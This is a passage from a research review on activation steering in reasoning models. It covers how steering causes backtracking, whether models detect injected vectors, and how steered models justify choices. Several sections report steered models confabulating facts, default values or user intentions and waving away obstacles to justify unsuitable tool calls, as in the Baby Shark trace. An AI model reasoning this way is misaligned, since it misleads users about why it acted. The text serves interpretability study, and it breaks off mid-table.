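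|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 58.5 | 55.6 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.5 | 64.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.4 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment direction, which was built for that purpose. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, steering toward low confidence raised the probability of a backtracking word by 40 points, and steering toward high confidence lowered it by 34. The commitment direction, however, had little effect on stated confidence.

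The two directions are also nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. One explanation is that low confidence leads to backtracking, while the commitment direction acts later, closer to the choice of words. Logit lens results fit this explanation. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction runs from words like "questionable" to "flawless", while the negative end of the commitment direction yields "However" and "But".

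Stated confidence tends to rise over the course of a trace, so the confidence direction might only have encoded how far the model had got. To check this, Cheng and colleagues made another version of the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. This version kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking.

The researchers then kept steering as the model continued from a mid-trace proposal. Steering toward high confidence shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average, with 4.2 fewer proposals. Steering toward low confidence added 2,511 tokens and 4.8 proposals. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.2 points at these strengths, which were chosen partly to preserve accuracy. But doubling the strength toward low confidence in Qwen 3 added about 14,000 tokens and lowered accuracy by 41 points.

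Weak steering toward high confidence from the first token made responses 8% to 20% shorter and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Waiting for 5,000 tokens before steering avoided most of the accuracy loss but saved fewer tokens.

More backtracking led to only slightly more changes of answer. Cheng and colleagues took wrong proposals on questions where the model had also proposed the right answer, in the same trace or another one, and let the model continue from them. Pooled over the three models, 16% of continuations ended with the right answer without steering, and 18% did with steering toward low confidence. When they started from correct proposals on questions that the model sometimes got wrong, the share that ended with a wrong answer rose from 9% to 11% with the same steering.

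These experiments show that steering along the confidence direction can cause backtracking, but not how much unsteered models rely on that direction. In unsteered R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, activations along the direction correlated with the probability of a backtracking word but were unrelated to whether the model stopped reasoning. In some traces, the model also ended a long search by giving up and settling for an answer without sounding confident.

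Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a similar direction using a different method in *The Value Axis*. They generated conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. They compared Qwen3-8B's activations just after a paragraph satisfied the rule with those just before. On AIME problems, activations along the resulting axis dropped right before the model backtracked. Steering toward the low end made the model backtrack more and made it less likely to say its answer would be correct.

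Jiang and colleagues also link the axis to preferences, though only for single words. They trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list. That word scored highest on the axis in 21% of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36% afterwards. If this holds more generally, a model might lose confidence by arguing for an option it doesn't prefer. However, raising an option's score in the prompt did not make the model choose it more often. The axis may therefore track how well the response is going rather than how attractive an option is.

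### Counting "waits" in steered traces

These results suggest that most of the "waits" in steered traces could have occurred without steering. Suppose that "wait" follows a proposed gamble in 60 of 100 steered traces, and in 55 of 100 unsteered traces that propose the same gamble (these numbers are invented). Steering would then account for only about five of the 60. Without the unsteered traces for comparison, the 60 would look like widespread self-correction. A baseline that high is plausible, given the 52% to 62% that Cheng and colleagues found on questions with right answers, but nobody appears to have measured it for preferences.

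What the model does after "wait" is more informative than how often it writes the word. If it then abandons the gamble in 30 of the 60 steered traces but 5 of the 55 unsteered ones, steering has changed the outcome of backtracking but hardly changed its frequency. Rates of "wait" should be calculated per proposal or per thousand tokens, because steering can lengthen a trace and leave room for more "waits".

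### Backtracking without detection

Another inference is that a steering vector could make a model backtrack just by lowering its confidence. For example, a vector for risk-seeking might also point partly toward low confidence. The model would then write "wait" more often, whatever the merits of the gamble, and further reasoning might bring it back to its usual choice. The trace would look like a recovery even if the model had detected neither the steering nor a mistake. This simpler explanation is an alternative to Goodfire's hypothesis that R1 recognises its own confusion, and to any similar account of the self-corrections in Llama-3.3-70B.

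To test this, a researcher can measure how far the vector points along the confidence direction. If û is the confidence direction scaled to length one, steering at strength α moves the activations along it by

c = α (v · û)

A negative c means a push toward low confidence. With v · û = −3 and α = 2, for example, c is −6. The researcher can then remove this component,

v′ = v − (v · û) û

and steer with v′ instead. If the push toward the gamble remains but the extra backtracking disappears, lowered confidence was probably the cause.

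Checking only the steered layer is not enough, because a steering vector with no component along the confidence direction could still lower confidence in later layers. The researcher should also run the model on the same fixed text with and without steering, and compare the activations along the confidence direction at later layers. The text has to be identical because a passage in favour of the gamble could lower confidence by itself.

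A drop in confidence would still not rule out detection, because detecting a problem could itself lower confidence. A useful test would apply the same vector to questions where the model already takes the gamble. The model should backtrack less on these questions if it backtracks because the vector pushes it away from its preference, but about as much if the vector simply lowers confidence. Reversing the vector on the original questions would not be a fair substitute, because that would also reverse the vector's effect on confidence.

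The timing of the drop in confidence also helps identify its cause. If confidence falls as soon as steering begins, before the model has written anything in favour of the gamble, the vector is the cause. If it falls only after the model has argued for the gamble, the argument may be the cause.

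## Does the model react to the steering itself or to the text it has written?

A steered model might write "wait" because some part of it responds directly to the disturbance the vector causes in its activations. Alternatively, the vector may lead the model to write something odd, and the model then corrects those words as it would correct them from any source.

If the model backtracks because of the text, an unsteered model should also object when it is given the same words as the start of its response. If it backtracks because of the steering itself, a steered model should sometimes stop even when its text is fine. The difference matters when steering preferences, because a vector can shift a choice without producing odd text. For example, "The gamble pays more on average" is a reasonable sentence, so a model that reacts only to its text may have no reason to stop after writing it.

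The most direct evidence comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who found the self-corrections in Llama-3.3-70B mentioned earlier. Llama-3.3-70B is not a reasoning model, and they steered it toward irrelevant topics, not preferences.

### Restarts in Llama-3.3-70B

McKenzie and colleagues use the term endogenous steering resistance for when a model returns to its task by itself while the steering is still on. They used 38 everyday prompts, such as how to add two fractions, fold a fitted sheet or start composting. In each trial they took a sparse autoencoder feature for an unrelated topic and added its direction to the activations at every token of the response.

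The experiments left out the 100 features most active in ordinary answers to the same prompt. They also left out features with abstract labels, because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. A risk-seeking vector is closer to these abstract features, so the results may overstate how often a model would correct a steered preference.

Features differ in how strongly they affect the model, so each one needed its own steering strength. The researchers searched for the strength at which the first attempt at an answer scored 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did the scoring. It split each response wherever the model explicitly started again, with words like "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt for relevance. A response counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first:

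recovery rate = (share of responses with a restart) × (share of those that improved)

For Llama-3.3-70B, this was 7.4% × 51%, or about 3.8%, over 4,877 responses. In one of them, the model had to explain how to calculate probability while researchers turned up a feature for body positions. It began with instructions for standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. Traces of the steering remained, including a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

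The 3.8% is a share of all responses, including those that never left the topic. Scores tended to be either high or near zero, and first attempts averaged 26. If on-topic answers scored about 90 and derailed ones 0, roughly 70% of responses were derailed, and the model recovered in about 5% of those. Most derailed responses stayed derailed, or at least never openly restarted.

Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models, all smaller than Llama-3.3-70B, recovered in less than 1% of responses. Four other judge models also ranked Llama-3.3-70B highest. McKenzie and colleagues can't say whether size, architecture or training explains the difference. The effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders, since steering with vectors made from random Wikipedia articles also led to recovery in 3.6% of 278 responses.

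Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials, so steering must cause every restart in Llama, either directly or through the text the model has written. Reasoning models often write "wait" without steering, so when they write it under steering, steering may not be the cause.

### The same kind of text without the vector

To separate the two explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic responses written under steering and had the unsteered model continue this text, called a prefill, as its own response. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the prefill, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. On the same prompts with steering on and no prefill, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

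Multiplying the two rates gives a recovery rate of roughly 7% to 13% without the vector and 1% to 1.5% with it. The off-topic text alone is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering seems to make the model less likely to restart and less likely to succeed.

The gap between the steered and unsteered models' restart rates may be smaller than it looks. Prefills came only from responses that stayed off topic long enough, which excluded prompts where the steered model corrected itself early. That helps explain why the steered model's restart rate is 2% to 3% in this comparison but 7.4% in the main experiment. The unsteered model's rate ranges from about the same as that 7.4% to twice as high.

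The restart rates can be arranged by what the model had written and whether the vector was on:

| Text so far | Vector off | Vector on |
|---|---|---|
| Off topic | 7.0–13.5% | 2–3% |
| On topic | 0% | not measured |

If steering itself can trigger a restart, a steered model should sometimes restart after text that contains no errors. This is the clearest prediction of the first explanation, and the table's empty cell is where the result would go. The top row is also flawed because the steered model was reacting to text it wrote itself, not to the same prefills. Running the prefills with the steering vector on would fix this.

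Models of the R1 family also react to odd text without a steering vector. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" in a model's output with a random word, such as "scarf", while the model answered simple factual questions. The 7-billion-parameter R1 distill produced a remark about an out-of-place word in 46% of its replies. The figure was 42% for the 32-billion-parameter distill and 33% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. Reasoning training isn't necessary for this reaction, since the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B also reached 46%.

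Almost no reply from any of the 19 models identified the real cause of the odd word. When models explained the word, they typically blamed a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the question. So the reason a model gives after "wait" is poor evidence of what triggered the correction.

### Staying on topic after a restart

After a restart, the vector is still pushing the model off topic. Ordinary text continuation could be enough to resist it, since a few sentences about fractions make more sentences about fractions likely. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recoveries by scoring three kinds of text for relevance, using a simpler judge than before:

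- steered text with nothing before it scored 8.7;
- steered text that followed an on-topic passage from the unsteered model scored 30.4;
- the text that the steered model actually wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5.

The on-topic passage, which was as long as the text after the correction, raised the score by 21.8 points. The natural recoveries were 45.8 points above the starting level, so on-topic context of the same length accounts for a little under half of the improvement.

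McKenzie and colleagues suggest three possible sources for the rest. The model's own correction may be a stronger cue than a generic passage on the topic. The act of correcting may also activate other internal mechanisms. The third possibility, and the only one that requires the model to detect the steering, is that it uses the disturbance itself as information about which direction to suppress.

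Selection could also explain much of the gap. The 447 cases were all recoveries, which means that the final attempt had already scored higher than the first. The on-topic passages had no such advantage, because their steered continuations counted whether they went well or badly. About half of all restarts fail. If the failures scored like steered text with no prefix, the average over all restarts would be

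0.51 × 54.5 + 0.49 × 8.7 ≈ 32

which is close to the 30.4 for the on-topic passage. The assumption about failed restarts is only a guess, but it shows that the unexplained half could be small or absent. To find out, researchers could keep the model's corrective sentence, generate several new continuations under steering, and score all of them.

### What changes the restart rate

Recoveries happen in a narrow band of steering strengths. When McKenzie and colleagues varied the strength, both restarts and recoveries peaked slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the output repetitive. The exact relationship between strength and these rates is uncertain, because there were only about 226 responses at each strength, and the peak restart rate of 2.7% is about six responses.

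Llama's restarts differ from what Goodfire saw in R1, which returned to its original behaviour when the steering strength went too high. The two may have different causes, so we can't use the restarts to explain R1's behaviour.

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in the restarts. They shuffled unsteered answers among the 38 prompts and found 26 features whose activity differed between matching and mismatched prompts and answers. Setting these features to zero during steering lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not lower either rate.

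The features contribute to restarts, but they don't favour the explanation that the model reacts to the steering itself. The researchers found them by comparing texts without any steering, so the features may only respond to whether an answer fits its question. In 146 recoveries, they were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic passage as in responses that needed no correction, but the off-topic text could cause that as easily as the steering could.

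A test on 20 new prompts gave weaker support for the features' role. Removing all 26 features lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from about 12 responses to 9. The paper's text describes the reduction as 30% to 45%, but these figures give about 25%. Roughly half of the features were no more active on off-topic text than on on-topic text, and removing only those that were less active on off-topic text also lowered the rate, so the features don't seem to simply detect off-topic text.

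Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. When the researchers told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of responses and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%, so about half of restarts still succeeded. Telling the model that a feature was steering it, and even naming the feature, helped less than telling it to watch for going off topic. That fits the explanation that the model reacts to the text it has written, though the prompts differ in too many ways for this to count as a test.

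Training can also produce restarts. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on responses that contain an off-topic passage, an acknowledgement of the mistake and then a proper answer. They trained only on the text from the acknowledgement onward, so that the model would not learn to go off topic. With more of these examples, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that helped did not rise. They report on their project page that recoveries rose from 0.4% to 18.3% of responses, an increase that came from more attempts.

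The lack of improvement is more striking because the training examples used the same 38 prompts as the test. The result also matters for the distilled reasoning models, which could have learned to write "wait" by imitation without getting better at correcting a steered error. But the researchers tried only one training method on one small model, and they did not steer the model during training.

### Can a model detect an injected concept?

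The other way to test the first explanation is to ask the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. He made each injected vector by taking the activations for a word such as "dust" or "poetry" and subtracting the average for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, and then named the concept correctly. If it had mentioned the word first, it could have inferred the injection from its own output.

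Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injections did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain the result.

Some failures looked more like the restarts in Llama. With a vector for amphitheatres injected in a late layer, Opus 4.1 first denied any injection, then wrote "my typical amphitheaters wait, that's odd" and changed its answer. By Lindsey's criterion this doesn't count as detection, because the model wrote "amphitheaters" before it said anything was odd.

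Later tests on models with public weights found that some models can detect an injection but are poor at identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its usable responses and Llama in 32%, with no false alarms in a few dozen control trials. The models often named the wrong concept, and 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

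They also checked whether odd text alone would produce such reports. They replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with an out-of-place word like "Bread", without injecting a vector. Neither model then claimed that someone had altered its activations, though odd text can make a model restart. The researchers turned off Qwen's thinking mode, so the result doesn't cover reasoning traces.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a similar split in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. It detected 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials. A signal with so little content might be enough to trigger "wait", but it could not show which way to correct, so the model would have to go over the problem again to return to its original choice.

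*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces part of the mechanism behind these reports in Gemma3-27B to two groups of features. One group, in the layers just after the injection, responds to disturbances in many directions and suppresses a second group in later layers, which otherwise promotes the answer "no". The base model, before any training as an assistant, reported an injection about equally often whether or not there was one.

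The model can detect much more than its default answer of "no" indicates. Removing the direction linked to refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found clear signs of detection in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but they faded in the final layers. Giving the model a document with arguments that such introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

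### Doubts about detection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) concludes that models' reports of being steered may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. The study added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had distinguished injections from ordinary trials, often called this an injection too. Even when given a third option for a manipulated prompt, they could not tell prompt manipulation from injection.

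Smaller models mostly do not report changes to their activations. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. He measured their answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. The models scored 0.5007, where chance is 0.5. A linear probe on the same activations, tested in two of the models, detected the change with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so the activations contained information that the models' answers did not reflect. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar result for injected pain states. These changed a model's behavior but did not produce more reports than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

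One exception in Ferrara's results was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which always gave the same answer about whether something had changed but was less confident in that answer after an intervention (AUROC 0.647). This fits the earlier suggestion that a vector might cause backtracking just by lowering confidence, even in a model that can't report the disturbance. Nobody appears to have tested in one model whether a disturbance lowers confidence and whether the lower confidence then causes backtracking.

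Most of these tests also tell the model what to look for, but a model steered in the middle of a task gets no such hint. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the injection. Such a low detection rate is a weak basis for explaining spontaneous corrections.

### Does detection help a model resist?

A model that reliably detects steering does not necessarily correct itself. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injected vectors. One of them, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, reported 5.8% of injections before training and 94.8% afterwards, with no false alarms on unaltered runs. The test used concepts that were not in the training data.

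They then steered five of the other models toward wrong answers to 150 factual questions. After the detection training, all five gave the targeted wrong answer more often, by between 4.3 and 25.4 percentage points. Part of the increase arose because the untrained models often wrote nonsense at high strengths, which did not count as the targeted answer, while the trained ones stayed fluent. Fine-tuning may also have made the models less robust in general. The results don't show that detection weakens resistance, but they give no sign that it helps.

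An earlier experiment by Lindsey suggests why steering might suppress corrections. He gave Claude a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated reply, such as "bread", in the model's place. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended when he added the vector for bread to its activations during the sentence, before the reply. Adding the vector after the reply had no similar effect.

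Reacting to the steering and reacting to the text may not be fully separate. A model may judge its text partly by comparing it with what its earlier activations had prepared it to write. If a vector is on throughout, it would shift both the text and what the model compares it with, so the model would accept the odd text as what it intended to write. This would fit the lower restart rate that McKenzie and colleagues found under steering, although general damage from the vector would also explain it.

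The evidence so far favors the explanation that Llama restarts in response to the text it has written, not to the steering itself. Some models carry a signal that something has disturbed their activations, but no experiment has connected that signal to a spontaneous correction. The result could be different when steering changes a model's preferences, because reasonable arguments for the steered choice give the model much less to correct than a lecture on body positions does.

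### Controls to run on a reasoning model

No published study appears to have run McKenzie and colleagues' main controls on a reasoning model steered toward a preference. For a model that normally takes a sure $500 over a gamble, the following would separate the explanations:

1. **Steered text, no vector.** Copy a steered trace up to the point where it favours the gamble, and let the unsteered model continue. If it returns to the $500 as often as the steered model does, the text is enough to explain the recovery.
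2. **Steered text, vector on.** Continue the same passage with steering. The difference from the first test is the effect of the vector on text that is identical in both.
3. **Ordinary text, vector on.** Start from an unsteered trace that has not yet favoured either option, switch on the vector, and count how often the model backtracks before it writes anything in favour of the gamble. This fills the empty cell in the table.
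4. **A random vector with the same impact.** Adjust its strength until it changes the model's next-token probabilities as much as the gamble vector does. Ferrara recommends matching impact because vectors of equal length can do very different amounts of damage. If both vectors cause equal backtracking, the model is reacting to disturbance in general.

As with the earlier counts of "wait", each test needs unsteered traces for comparison. In the first test, an unsteered reasoning model that continues an argument for the gamble may prefer the $500 because that is its usual choice, without finding any fault in the argument. Researchers could check this by prefilling an equally strong argument that the model wrote without steering, for instance when asked to make the case for gambling. If the model abandons both arguments equally often, it is not reacting to anything specific to the steered text.

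## When does the reasoning justify the steered choice instead of correcting it?

Steered reasoning models often argue for the choice that steering favours. The clearest evidence comes from decisions about whether to use a tool, where thinking made a model easier to steer. Preferences may be even easier to shift, because a model may have nothing else to check them against.

### Steering the decision to use a tool

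An AI assistant with access to tools, such as a weather service, must decide whether a request needs one. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) steered this decision in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two benchmarks. When2Call mixes requests that a tool can handle with requests that the model should answer directly, ask a question about or decline. The other, which they built from parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple tool requests with requests that none of the available tools fit.

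They first trained linear probes to predict the decision from activations just before the reasoning trace. The probes' AUROC was above 0.95 (chance is 0.5) in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the other. More than 80% of the time, the decision a probe predicted before the trace matched the one it predicted at the end. The models therefore usually leaned toward a decision before writing anything, though they sometimes changed it while reasoning.

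The steering vector was the mean activation on requests where the model called a tool minus the mean on requests where it did not, taken at the same early point. Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector to induce tool calls and subtracted it to suppress them, both while the model processed the prompt and at every token it wrote. The results therefore don't show what would have happened if they had steered only before the reasoning began.

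Each test used 100 requests that were not used to make the vector. The researchers tried to induce tool calls on requests where the unsteered model made none, and to suppress them on requests where it did call a tool. The table gives flip rates in percent. The steering strengths were 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where much larger activations required strengths of 10, 20 and 30.

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls | Low strength | Medium | High | High, thinking off |
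|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | induced | 16 | 38 | 62 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | suppressed | 10 | 26 | 49 | 18 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | induced | 11 | 32 | 53 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | suppressed | 6 | 12 | 26 | 20 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | induced | 3 | 13 | 21 | n/a |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | suppressed | 10 | 9 | 11 | n/a |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | induced | 29 | 52 | 79 | n/a |
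| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | suppressed | 9 | 27 | 58 | n/a |

As a control, the researchers steered with vectors of similar size from the unrelated task of judging statements true or false. These vectors flipped no decisions in any model or benchmark. General disturbance and chance variation between runs are therefore unlikely to explain the original flips, since either would have produced some flips under the unrelated vectors too.

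The table's 49% figure for suppressed calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call is uncertain because it conflicts with the paper's breakdown of trace lengths, which lists 45 flipped and 55 resisted cases. The counts for the other seven settings match, and a difference of four cases doesn't affect the conclusions.

### Thinking made the model easier to steer

Qwen3-4B's flip rate was higher with thinking on than off, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning mainly gave the model time to correct itself. At the highest strength, steering induced tool calls in 62% of When2Call cases with thinking on and 29% with thinking off. The flip rate was also higher with thinking on in the other three comparisons, although the gap for suppressed calls on BFCL (26% against 20%) is small enough to be due to chance.

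One explanation is that the model builds a case for the steered choice in its reasoning and then follows it. Another is that the reasoning trace gives the vector hundreds more tokens to act on. The researchers steered every token, so their comparison can't distinguish between the two. Reasoning did not protect the model from steering here, unlike in the bias experiment, where steering barely affected the R1 distill but did affect ordinary Llama.

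### Six kinds of change in the reasoning

To find out how the reasoning changed, Esakkiraja and colleagues gave two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, pairs of responses from the strongest steering tests. Each pair contained the unsteered and the steered response to one request. The judges put the change into one of six categories:

- seamless divergence: the steered response reaches a different decision fluently, with no visible conflict;
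- confabulated support: it invents facts, default values or user intentions to justify its decision;
- constraint override: it acknowledges an obstacle, such as missing information, and dismisses it with a weak reason;
- inflated deliberation: it hedges or re-evaluates much more than the unsteered response;
- decision instability: it argues toward one decision, then shifts direction;
- no meaningful difference: it differs only on the surface.

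The judges agreed on 602 of about 800 pairs. The table adds up these pairs across both models and both benchmarks.

| Category | Induced, flipped | Induced, resisted | Suppressed, flipped | Suppressed, resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless divergence | 1 | 2 | 23 | 1 |
| Confabulated support | 108 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Constraint override | 48 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inflated deliberation | 0 | 28 | 29 | 76 |
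| Decision instability | 4 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
| No meaningful difference | 0 | 120 | 0 | 119 |
| Total | 161 | 154 | 88 | 199 |

When steering induced a tool call, the model almost always invented support or dismissed an obstacle (156 of 161 cases). This is partly because often no tool fitted the request, or the user had left out necessary information, so a model arguing for a call had to make something up. The judges also saw each response's final decision, which may have made them more likely to judge the reasons for an unsuitable call to be invented.

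When steering suppressed a tool call, the reasoning showed more conflict, often hedging or changing direction before the model dropped the call. The model can usually produce some reason for not calling a tool, such as a detail the user might need to clarify.

In 239 of the 353 resisted cases, the judges saw no meaningful difference from the unsteered response, so the model probably never moved toward the steered choice and had nothing to correct. Decision instability is the category closest to recovery, but 36 of its 38 cases ended in the steered choice.

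There may be more recoveries than that, because the judges had to pick one category per pair and could have labeled a trace that leaned toward the steered choice and then reversed as inflated deliberation. In the two BFCL suppression tests, the judges disagreed most often about these two categories. Counting only the pairs labeled as recoveries gives 2 of 353, or less than 1%. If all 104 resisted cases with inflated deliberation were also recoveries, the total would be 106, or 30%.

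### Longer traces without a change of mind

Reasoning traces sometimes grew much longer even when steering failed to change the model's decision. When steering failed to suppress Qwen3-4B's tool calls on When2Call, the average trace grew from 208 tokens without steering to 477 with it. In the same kind of case, GLM-Z1-9B's average trace on BFCL grew from 259 to 565 tokens. But when steering failed to induce tool calls in Qwen3-4B, trace length hardly changed on either benchmark.

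In one of the longer traces, the user wants the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state. Without steering, Qwen3-4B calls the weather tool almost at once. Under steering, it raises the possibility that the tool accepts only cities, considers Cancún and Tulum, nearly decides to tell the user about the problem, and then makes the same call. The steered trace is 3.6 times as long. The final decision shows resistance, and the trace resembles a recovery, but the model had nothing to correct except the doubt that steering had produced.

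The flipped cases also had longer unsteered traces on average than the resisted ones in all eight settings, although in one setting the difference was trivial. For induced calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, flipped cases averaged 420 tokens and resisted cases 158. The flipped requests may have been harder for the model from the start, making its initial choice weaker and easier for steering to change. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore just be a strong initial preference.

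### "Wait" in the Baby Shark trace

In another example, the user tells Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model reasons that this tool can't play music and tells the user so.

The steered trace starts in much the same way. The model notes that the tool adjusts the volume and that the user asked about playing music. This mismatch is reason enough not to call the tool. But then the model writes "Wait, maybe they want to play the baby Shark song", repeats that the available tool is the volume control, concludes that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and makes that call.

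Here the model writes "wait" when it abandons its correct objection and starts to rationalise. A researcher who counted each "wait" as self-correction would count this trace as resistance, even though the model made the steered choice.

The reasoning can also correct the steered choice. In another trace, steering toward a tool call leads the model to say that it needs a weather function, although the user asked for an application's name and version. The model then goes through the available tools, finds that none fits, and declines to call one, as it did without steering. The word "wait" does not appear in the published excerpt. Here the model could check its first idea against the list of tools, but having that information does not guarantee a correction, since in the Baby Shark trace the model reads the tool description correctly and ignores it.

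### False premises and conclusions that do not follow

Cox and colleagues found similar rationalisation in five ordinary chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models wrote out some reasoning before answering yes-or-no questions of four kinds:

- whether a sentence contains an anachronism;
- whether a statement follows from given premises;
- whether an action is socially acceptable;
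- whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

The researchers took the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers at the last token before the reasoning. This direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 in most cases. It was weakest on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), the task where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most. This suggests that the models worked out those answers while writing.

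They then used the direction to steer every token after the prompt, on questions the model had answered correctly. For comparison, they steered with random vectors of the same length at right angles to the answer direction. A strong random vector can also change many answers, because a model that has stopped reasoning properly will guess, and a guess on a balanced yes-or-no question is wrong half the time. For every model and task, the answer direction flipped more answers than the random vectors did.

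When an answer flipped, another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Cox and colleagues used these two judgements to define three kinds of failure.

In confabulation, the model states something false that supports the steered answer. One model judged a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible after writing that he "is a basketball player". In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. In hallucination, a premise is false and the conclusion doesn't follow.

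Hallucination was the most common category, accounting for 108 of a random sample of 200 flipped answers. The judge classified another 47 as confabulations, 40 as non-entailment and 5 as sound. Only the confabulations and sound arguments, about a quarter of the sample (52 of 200), had conclusions that followed from their premises. Hallucination also became more common as steering strength rose, so many flips at high strengths may reflect damaged reasoning more than skilful rationalisation.

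Cases where the written reasoning does not entail the answer are the best evidence that steering can change an answer without acting through that reasoning. But the steering vector was also active while the model wrote its answer, so it could have pushed the model directly toward the word "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest turning the vector off before the answer begins.

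### Why GPT-OSS 20B hardly moved

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Steering flipped its answers at a negligible rate compared with the random vectors. On three of the four tasks, its activations before the reasoning predicted the answer much less well than in the chat models. On the fourth, anachronisms, the AUROC was above 0.9, but steering still failed.

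Reasoning models seem to work out most answers in the trace, so an early leaning would have less influence on the result. Reinforcement learning could produce this, because it rewards models for traces that lead to correct answers.

However, the tool experiments show that this isn't true of reasoning models in general. Esakkiraja and colleagues also used a direction from just before the trace, and steering with it flipped up to 79% of decisions. The tasks differ, so GPT-OSS 20B might still depend less on its early leanings than those models do.

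Another possible explanation is that GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because they thought such a model needed a different steering technique.

A pilot test in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* supports this explanation. In Qwen-3.5-122B, another mixture-of-experts model, a preference direction predicted the model's valuations of tasks even better than in Gemma-3-27B. But the probability of choosing the steered task differed by only 6 percentage points between positive and negative steering, compared with 94 points in Gemma. Raising the steering strength up to 40-fold did not produce a comparable effect. Thinking was turned off, so reasoning could not have counteracted the steering. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, but it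 shows that a direction can predict choices well and still steer them poorly for causes other than reasoning.

### What can a preference be checked against?

To correct itself, a model needs a standard to check its answer against. It can check a sum by redoing it, or a claim about a tool by rereading the tool's description. But if it prefers a sure $500 to a gamble, the only standard may be its own disposition, which steering changes. When the model writes "wait" and reconsiders the options, the steering vector is still active and may push it toward the gamble again.

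A simple formula makes the argument's predictions clearer. Suppose that each time the model reconsiders, the log-odds of the steered choice change by

change = r + d + s

where r is the effect of any outside standard, d is the effect of the model's own disposition, and s is the push from steering. Positive numbers favour the steered choice. With invented values, the cases look like this:

| Case | r | d | s | Change | Effect of reconsidering |
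|---|---|---|---|---|---|
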